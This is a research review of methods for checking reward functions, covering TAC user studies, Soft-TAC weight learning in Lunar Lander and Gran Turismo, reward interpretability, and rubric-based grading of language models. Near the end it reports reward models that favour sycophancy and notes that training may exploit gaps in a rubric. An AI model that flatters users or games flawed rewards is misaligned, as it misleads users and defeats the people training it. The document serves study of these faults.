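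Choosing the function with the lower second number would have given the right answer every time in this study. That number is the reward for being hungry but not thirsty, the usual condition of an agent that stays at the water. The rule wouldn't work in general, because rescaling a function can change which number is lower, but some people may have used it to succeed without the score.

Another problem is that the same measure, the number of steps without hunger, determined both the expert's ranking and which reward function counted as better. The score was therefore based on perfect information about the goal, which a real expert's ranking would not provide.

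The study also had no condition in which software picked the function with the higher score, so it isn't clear whether people contributed anything. They may have just followed the higher score, in which case the remaining errors could have come from people overruling it. Muslimani and colleagues did not test whether people would notice a misleading score. That question matters more outside the laboratory, because a person who relies on a score may stop checking the function itself.

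*The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts*, a follow-up by some of the same researchers, acknowledges that choosing between two finished reward functions in such a small world is not a realistic design task. In its study, practitioners used the score while setting the weights of a reward function themselves.

### Right about the best run, wrong about the poor ones

Participants had to say which function better matched the expert's preferences, but the researchers marked them on how well agents learned. These can come apart, and [−0.05, 0.2, 1.0, 1.0] is a good example. The rough calculation used earlier for Hungry Thirsty gives these average rewards per step:

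| Behaviour | Food 3 steps away | Food 9 steps away |
|---|---|---|
| Stay at the water | 0.175 | 0.175 |
| Go back and forth to eat | 0.61 | 0.30 |

Eating is the better choice in both layouts, so the optimal policy appears to do the task. A participant who worked this out might reasonably have accepted the reward function, even though the trained agents averaged only 1.6 steps without hunger.

The function does much worse at ranking poor runs. Suppose an agent eats for ten steps, gets thirsty and never finds the water again. Leaving out discounting and the walk to the food, it collects 10 × 1.0 + 190 × (−0.05) = 0.5 over a 200-step episode. An agent that stays at the water and never eats collects about 200 × 0.175 = 35. The first agent did better on the task, but the function ranks it far below the second. An untrained agent has mostly poor runs to learn from, so it may well learn to stay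 at the water before it discovers anything better.

TAC can detect such a fault if the ranked trajectories include poor runs. This is an advantage over checks that consider only the optimal policy, which is partly why Muslimani and colleagues recommend the score. But the result depends heavily on which runs a person ranks. In a student research poster, *Evaluating the Alignment of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning*, Khandoker, Muslimani and Taylor scored human-written functions for Hungry Thirsty on runs of different quality. On the best runs, 5% of the functions were misaligned with the task metric, compared with 78% on the worst.

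Some reversals do no harm, however. In *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026) studied the imperfect rewards that developers use to train language models. They prove, in a simplified setting, that an error usually makes little difference if the model is very unlikely to produce the affected answer, or if the answer's reward stays below what the model already earns on average. An error can even help when mediocre answers are much more common than excellent ones. The model may get stuck producing mediocre answers, and a reward that wrongly scores them low pushes it to keep improving. The researchers' ranking measures, which account for such effects, usually predicted the trained model's performance better than a plain count of correct rankings, but the predictions were sometimes still weak.

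### How many trajectories, and which ones?

Muslimani and colleagues measured how much the score varies with the number of trajectories. They scored 54 reward functions on random sets of different sizes, repeating this 50 times for each size, and compared the results with scores from 1,200 trajectories.

| Trajectories ranked | Average rank correlation with the scores from 1,200 |
|---|---|
| 10 | 0.80 |
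| 12 | 0.83 |
| 25 | 0.93 |
| 100 | 0.98 |
| 500 | 0.99 |

They conclude that 12 may be enough in this environment. A correlation of 0.83 means that, ignoring ties, a set of 12 ranks about 91% of pairs of reward functions in the same order as the large set does. That is enough to reject a very bad function, but a designer comparing two similar ones would sometimes pick the wrong one.

The test also compares small samples with a larger sample of the same kind, so it can't reveal faults that don't show up in the larger sample. According to the paper's appendix, the runs came from agents at different stages of training on the task metric. Every run started in the same place, with food and water in neighbouring corners. The fixed start keeps shaping from affecting the score, but it also excludes the layouts in which many experts' reward functions fail.

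The researchers also kept only runs with at least one step without hunger, which excludes an agent that drinks for the whole episode. In general, they advise ranking different kinds of runs, such as those from agents trained on different reward functions. This should help because agents trained only on the correct goal may never show the odd behaviour that a faulty reward encourages.

Wang and colleagues showed that TAC can fail completely when the trajectories are too similar. In one task, an agent had to fetch a key, open a door and reach a goal. They altered the true reward by adding either a small or a large bonus for reaching an irrelevant square. For each version of the task, they compared five runs by a fully trained agent with five by a half-trained one. TAC gave the true reward and both altered versions a perfect 1.0. The same happened with a simulated running robot when they added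 a bonus for keeping its body at a certain height.

This test was harsh because the runs came from only two policies, both trained on the true reward. Wang and colleagues propose a rival score, for which they generate a series of policies between the worse agent and the better one and check whether the reward function ranks them in that order. In the key-and-door task, the true reward scored 0.98, the version with the small bonus 0.64 and the version with the large one 0.48. But the method assumes that the preferred runs come from an optimal agent, and it requires new runs in the environment. Wang and colleagues also caution that even a high score applies only to the kinds of behaviour the original trajectories cover.

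More complex tasks may need far more comparisons. Ma, Subramanian and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Reward Design for Gran Turismo*, used TAC to filter reward functions that a language model had written for a racing game. Another AI model watched the trained agents and chose the better one in each pair, and a new function passed the filter if it agreed well enough with those choices. Ma and colleagues found that the score needed about 100 comparisons to be comfortably better than guessing at predicting which of two functions would produce the preferred agent. Their filter never had more than 40, so they concluded that it had probably contributed little. A ranking of 12 trajectories provides 66 comparisons, but the number needed in one environment is a poor guide to the number needed in another.

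### Whose ranking?

The score treats the person's ranking as correct. If an expert thought a one-in-ten chance of a crash was acceptable, the driving function that scored 0.67 against the cautious person's ranking would score 1.0 against the expert's.

Experts also disagree. Ma and colleagues asked ten people who knew the racing game to judge pairs of agents on winning, obeying the rules and good sportsmanship. Two people who judged the same pair agreed 78.5% of the time. If nobody declares a tie, that corresponds to a TAC of 2 × 0.785 − 1 = 0.57. A reward function that captured one judge's preferences perfectly would therefore score only about 0.57 against a typical colleague's judgments. A middling score may reflect disagreement between people rather than a fault in the function.

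Muslimani and colleagues acknowledge that their time comparison leaves out the time needed to make the ranking. A consistent person can rank 12 runs with about 30 well-chosen comparisons, but must watch the recordings first. Better tools may speed this up. *Interactive Groupwise Comparison for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes a visual interface for comparing many behaviours at once. With it, experts gave 86.7% more preferences in the same time than with ordinary pairwise comparison, although it took longer to learn and required more mental effort.

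The time spent ranking trajectories is easier to justify when a designer has many drafts to compare. The designer can use one ranking to score any number of reward functions, whereas the usual method requires training a new agent for each. For a single choice between two functions, ranking the trajectories could take longer than the roughly five minutes that the score saved participants over four choices.

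## Should people set reward weights themselves or have them learned?

Designers often have to decide how much each feature in a reward function counts. They can set these weights by hand, or compare trajectories and let software find weights that fit their answers. In one small experiment, learned weights did about as well as weights set by people who could see an alignment score, and better than weights set by people who couldn't. With learned weights, people don't have to work out the numbers, but they still have to choose the features and the trajectories to compare, and decide which trajectories they prefer.

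### Eight weights by hand

*The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* reports a study in which 11 practitioners tuned a reward function for Lunar Lander, a simulation in which a craft must land on a pad between two flags. The reward is a weighted sum of eight features. Four are changes in distance from the pad, speed, tilt and leg contact. The others are use of the side engine, use of the main engine, crashing and landing safely. One researcher acted as the domain expert and chose the better clip in each of 148 pairs. Participants saw 15 of these pairs and tried to find weights that matched the expert's choices.

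Whenever participants changed a weight, the software recalculated the return of both clips in every pair. Five people saw only these returns. The other six, assigned at random, also saw the alignment score, TAC.

The score gave participants no new information, because they could have worked it out by counting pairs. If 12 of the 15 pairs agree with the expert and 3 disagree, the score is (12 − 3) / 15 = 0.6. In the earlier study, where people chose between two finished reward functions, those without the score had no returns either, so the score saved people from both adding up rewards and counting agreements. In the Lunar Lander study, software added up the rewards for everyone, so the groups differed only in whether they saw the count as a single number.

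The researchers trained five agents on each person's final reward function and tested them in 125 runs. Agents landed on the pad in 63% of runs for the group with the score and 20% for the group without it (p = 0.042). People with the score also reported about 30% less workload on the NASA-TLX questionnaire (p = 0.02).

| What the participant saw | Final alignment score | Runs that landed on the pad | Adjustments |
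|---|---|---|---|
| Returns only | 0.24 | 0% | 79 |
| Returns only | 0.41 | 0% | 54 |
| Returns only | 0.61 | 0% | 21 |
| Returns only | 0.64 | 99% | 86 |
| Returns only | 0.68 | 0% | 8 |
| Returns and score | 0.42 | 0% | 16 |
| Returns and score | 0.62 | 100% | 5 |
| Returns and score | 0.73 | 17% | 55 |
| Returns and score | 0.75 | 60% | 19 |
| Returns and score | 0.76 | 100% | 80 |
| Returns and score | 0.81 | 99% | 89 |

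Most of the reward functions worked either almost every time or never, so one person could change a group's average a great deal. If one more person without the score had found weights that worked, that group's average would have been about 40%. The test was also one-sided, so it could detect only an advantage from the score. A two-sided test would give a p-value of about 0.08. A rough 95% interval for the difference runs from 19 percentage points in favour of the group without the score to the largest possible difference in favour of the group with it. The workload result is firmer and would be significant in a two-sided test. People made an average of 44 adjustments with the score and 50 without, but individuals varied so much that this difference means little.

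The score does seem to have detected serious errors. Three functions scored below 0.5, and each had a weight with the wrong sign. One gave 20 points for crashing, and the other two rewarded the lander for moving away from the pad. None of the agents trained on these functions landed on the pad. One participant submitted one of these functions even though they could see its low score.

Above 0.6, the score was a much poorer guide. One function scored 0.68 but its agents never landed on the pad, while another scored 0.62 and its agents always did. Both gave 10 for a safe landing, −10 for a crash and the same weights for distance and leg contact. They differed in their weights for speed and tilt, and the first also deducted 0.1 for each engine on every step it fired.

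Over many steps, that small deduction can outweigh the 10 points for landing. Ignoring discounting and the other terms, a lander that fires one engine for 200 steps and then lands safely gets 10 − 20 = −10, the same as one that crashes without firing an engine. The researchers didn't test whether the engine penalty caused the failure, but experts often overlooked this kind of sum in Hungry Thirsty.

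### Learning weights from the same preferences

Since tuning was laborious even with the score, the researchers had software adjust the weights instead. It can't easily maximize TAC directly, because a small change to a weight usually leaves every pair in the same order and the score unchanged. The software therefore gets no hint about which way to move. *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* replaces TAC with a smooth version called Soft-TAC:

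Soft-TAC = average over all pairs of y × tanh(α(G₁ − G₂))

G₁ and G₂ are the returns of the two trajectories. The label y is 1 if the person prefers the first and −1 if they prefer the second. The function tanh rises from −1 to 1, steeply near zero and very little far from zero. The parameter α (alpha) controls the steepness. With a very large α, each pair contributes almost exactly 1 or −1, which gives the ordinary TAC if there are no ties. The experiments used α = 1.

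The usual method instead turns the difference in returns into a probability:

P(person prefers the first) = exp(G₁) / (exp(G₁) + exp(G₂))

The software then minimizes the cross-entropy loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the person's choice. The table shows how strongly one pair of trajectories pushes the software to raise the preferred trajectory's return relative to the other's.

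| Preferred return minus other return | Push under cross-entropy | Push under Soft-TAC |
|---|---|---|
| −5 (badly wrong) | 0.99 | 0.0002 |
| −1 | 0.73 | 0.42 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 0.27 | 0.42 |
| 5 (clearly right) | 0.007 | 0.0002 |

Under cross-entropy, the pairs that the reward function gets most wrong have the most influence, while under Soft-TAC they have almost none. This helps if the person clicked the wrong clip or based the choice on something the features can't express. The researchers prove that, as α grows without limit, wrong labels don't change the best solution, provided that each pair is more likely to be labelled correctly than not and that some available reward function fits all the correct labels.

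But a badly misjudged pair may also be the only evidence of a serious fault. If only a few comparisons in a large set involve a crash, Soft-TAC could produce weights that get every crash comparison wrong.

The researchers ran each method ten times on the expert's 148 comparisons and trained agents on the resulting weights.

| Source of the weights | Range of alignment scores | Runs that landed on the pad |
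|---|---|---|
| People who saw returns only | 0.24 to 0.68 | 20% |
| People who saw returns and score | 0.42 to 0.81 | 63% |
| Learned with cross-entropy | 0.80 to 0.85 | 50% |
| Learned with Soft-TAC | 0.81 to 0.88 | 70% |
| Lunar Lander's standard reward | 0.62 | 100% |

Soft-TAC did better than people who worked without the score (p = 0.04), but its advantages over cross-entropy (p = 0.29) and over people who had the score (p = 0.41) could easily be due to chance. The comparison with people is also uneven, because the software learned from all 148 pairs and the participants saw only 15.

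The standard reward matched the expert's choices less often than any of the learned rewards did, but agents trained on it always landed on the pad. One reason may be that the expert considered more than landing. For example, when both clips showed failures, the expert preferred a quick crash to a long hover before an inevitable crash, because crashing sooner saved fuel. A reward function fitted closely to such choices can be worse for landing.

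The researchers also trained neural networks as reward models for a simulated robot arm and a hopping robot, using other people's ratings of recorded runs. The two methods again gave similar results. The hopping robots earned about 1,000 points under the true reward, compared with 2,540 for robots trained on it directly.

### Driving styles in Gran Turismo 7

Cross-entropy and Soft-TAC differed most clearly in Gran Turismo 7, a realistic racing game. To teach fast driving, the researchers automatically labelled 1,429 pairs of laps by lap time and used each method to learn one weight, for progress along the track. The learned weight was about 0.5 with cross-entropy and about 7 with Soft-TAC, compared with 1 in the standard reward. The average best lap was 277.7 seconds with cross-entropy, 276.0 with the standard reward and 270.7 with Soft-TAC.

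The two learned reward functions had almost the same alignment scores, 0.965 and 0.97. The larger progress weight hardly changed how the laps ranked, but it made progress count for much more relative to the other terms, whose weights stayed fixed.

In a second experiment, experts ranked races from most aggressive to most timid, and the software learned the weights for overtaking and collisions. Aggressive agents trained with Soft-TAC had about 24 collisions per race, compared with 9 under the standard reward, but didn't overtake more. Timid agents had about 1 collision, compared with 4. For every reward function, the researchers selected the trained policies that showed each style most strongly, so the comparison is fair, but the figures don't describe typical agents.

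The timid reward functions had alignment scores of about −0.27, so, ignoring ties, they ranked nearly two-thirds of the pairs in the wrong order, even though the software had tried to maximize agreement. It could change only two weights and couldn't make either negative, so perhaps no available function fitted the preferences. The agents still drove timidly, because the learned weights gave them no reward for overtaking and a large penalty for collisions. A designer who looked only at the score would probably have rejected a function that worked. Its effect is fairly easy to guess from the two weights.

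### From objectives to weights

In both experiments the researchers had already chosen the features. *A Framework for Designing Reward Functions*, by Shi and Knox, covers that choice as well. The designer starts with a written description of the task, lists objectives, and asks why each one matters until only fundamental ones remain. For a car, "avoid traffic" and "avoid construction" both become "minimize time". The designer then finds a way to measure each objective, such as the trip's duration in seconds.

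This usually produces more measurements than the reward function needs, so the next step removes redundant ones. The designer draws a diagram of which measurements affect which others and gives each a cost. A measurement counts as covered if it is in the reward function or if all its direct causes are covered. Software then finds the set with the lowest total cost that covers everything the designer wants to account for. If hard braking and sharp turns are the only causes of passenger discomfort in the diagram, the reward function can use those two instead of a passenger survey. But if the designer has forgotten another cause, such as a hot cabin, the software will still treat discomfort as covered.

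The last step finds the weights by asking people to compare imagined trajectories. Suppose a reward function deducts *a* points for each minute of travel and *b* points each time the car brakes hard. If a person would accept five extra minutes to avoid braking hard once, then *b* ≥ 5*a*. If they would refuse ten extra minutes, then *b* ≤ 10*a*. The next question might be about seven and a half minutes. With more features, each answer rules out part of a region of possible weights, and the software picks questions that cut through the middle of what is left. The number of questions grows roughly in proportion to the number of features. The result is a set of weight vectors that all fit every answer.

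Shi and Knox point out that the answers can never contradict each other, because some weights always remain whichever trajectory the person prefers. A careless answer therefore never shows up as a contradiction. It permanently rules out the weights the person wanted, and later questions only narrow down the wrong region. Soft-TAC and PICK, a tool for temporal logic, can both tolerate some wrong answers.

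People still have to decide which objectives are fundamental, which measurements represent them, what causes what and which trajectory is better. These decisions are easy to get wrong. In the paper's driving example, the measurement for collisions is peak acceleration, or how sharply acceleration changes. A car that hits a pedestrian may hardly slow down, so this measurement could miss some of the worst collisions, and no choice of weights would correct that. Shi and Knox present the method and its mathematics without experiments or a user study, so it isn't known how well people would make these decisions.

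### Reading a reward model

When software learns a few weights for features that people understand, a designer can at least check the signs and work out some trade-offs. A reward function learned as a neural network has no such weights to read. Michaud, Gleave and Russell (2020), in *Understanding Learned Reward Functions*, were among the first to try to interpret a reward function of this kind. They argue that an agent's goal may be easier to understand than its behaviour. For example, a passenger driven to the airport can predict the destination even if they can't predict the turns.

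They trained networks to reproduce the known rewards of simple games and used two kinds of saliency map to see which parts of the image affected the output. They then tested their guesses on hand-edited images. In one game, an agent earned 1 for moving onto a goal square, which disappeared when the agent covered it. The maps suggested that the network had instead learned to give 1 whenever no goal was visible. When the researchers deleted the goal from the image, the network did give about 1. When they added a second goal, it gave about 0 for reaching the first.

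Despite this seemingly serious fault, agents trained on the network's rewards in a version with two goals did almost as well as agents trained on the true reward. The network gave about 0 reward at a goal and slightly negative rewards elsewhere, so reaching a goal was still the best option. Michaud and colleagues note that the network would fail badly if the game contained an object that removed all the goals. Their methods could show what the network responded to, but not whether this would change an agent's behaviour.

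Very different reward functions can rank behaviour identically. Jenner and Gleave (2022), in *Preprocessing Reward Functions for Interpretability*, therefore simplify a reward function before plotting it. Their software uses potential-based shaping, which leaves the optimal policy unchanged, and looks for the shaping that makes the rewards as simple as possible. In one version, "simple" means most rewards are close to zero, and in another it means rewards change little from one step to the next.

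When the researchers disguised a simple reward on a 10 × 10 grid by adding shaping, the method turned a confusing map of positive and negative numbers back into something close to a single reward at the goal. Reward models learned from simulated preferences or demonstrations remained noisy after simplification, which suggests that they contained real errors rather than just complicated versions of the right reward. Jenner and Gleave also warn that training an agent on the simplified function may produce different behaviour from training it on the original.

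Neither paper tested its methods on other readers. The researchers interpreted the maps and plots themselves, and they knew the true reward in each case.

### Grading language models

Developers now use reward models and written grading rubrics to train language models. Several studies from 2025 and 2026 had people check these rubrics, but none of those discussed here asked people to predict how a model would behave after training.

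For *mR3* (2025), annotators rated how well rubrics fitted the task and how clearly they separated one score from another. For *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), researchers checked an AI judge's grades for 100 responses and agreed with about 91% of its decisions on individual criteria, weighted by importance. In *RubricBench* (2026), two people used rubrics to choose the better response in 100 pairs. They were right 92% of the time with rubrics written by people and 61% with rubrics written by a language model. So people can apply a good rubric, but doing so is closer to checking one trajectory against a formula than to predicting what training will produce. Even the scores can be hard to predict, because a rubric's wording and format can affect how an AI judge applies it (*A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*,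 2026).

Researchers often find faults in reward models by measuring them. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five high-quality reward models and found persistent biases related to length, overconfidence and sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear.

He, Wu and colleagues (*RewardExplainer*, 2026) trained a language model to describe in plain English what a reward model favours, such as friendly and validating language. To test a description, they added the feature it named to the lower-scoring response and removed it from the higher-scoring one. Both scores moved as expected for at most 48% of the descriptions, compared with 35% to 38% for descriptions by GPT-4o, an older general-purpose model. Another language model judged the descriptions, so the results don't show whether the descriptions help people. Using AI in place of human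 readers is risky because, as *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) finds, a language model can predict another model's output without using the explanation it is given.

In *From Constitutions to Control*, Gaebler, Isley and colleagues (2026) combined learning with manual correction. They turned Anthropic's published principles for its model Claude into 329 rubric items and used 89 of them in a weighted sum. Software learned the weights from rankings by the language models the researchers planned to train. For one of the three models, Gemma 3 12B, the learned weight on sycophancy was positive, although the principles explicitly discourage sycophancy. The researchers could see this weight and replace it with a penalty. All three models then became much less likely to rate a text more highly just because the user liked it.

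A limited set of features can also keep some bad preferences out of the reward. Gaebler and colleagues added gender stereotypes to the preference data for a job-recommendation task. Neural reward models passed much of this bias on to the trained models, while the rubric passed on little. The rubric had an item for treating people differently by gender but no way to represent which gender benefited.

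This is the best case for learning the weights first and then reading and correcting them. People tuning Lunar Lander by hand made sign errors, and so did the software that learned from Gemma's rankings, but both errors are visible in a list of weights. However, the researchers were already looking for sycophancy and didn't test whether someone else would have spotted it among 89 weights. They also trained the models on the highest-scoring responses from a fixed collection, which gave the models less opportunity to exploit faults in the reward than reinforcement learning would. If the rubric has no item for a behaviour, there is no weight to correct, but training may still encourage that behaviour if it raises scores on other items.
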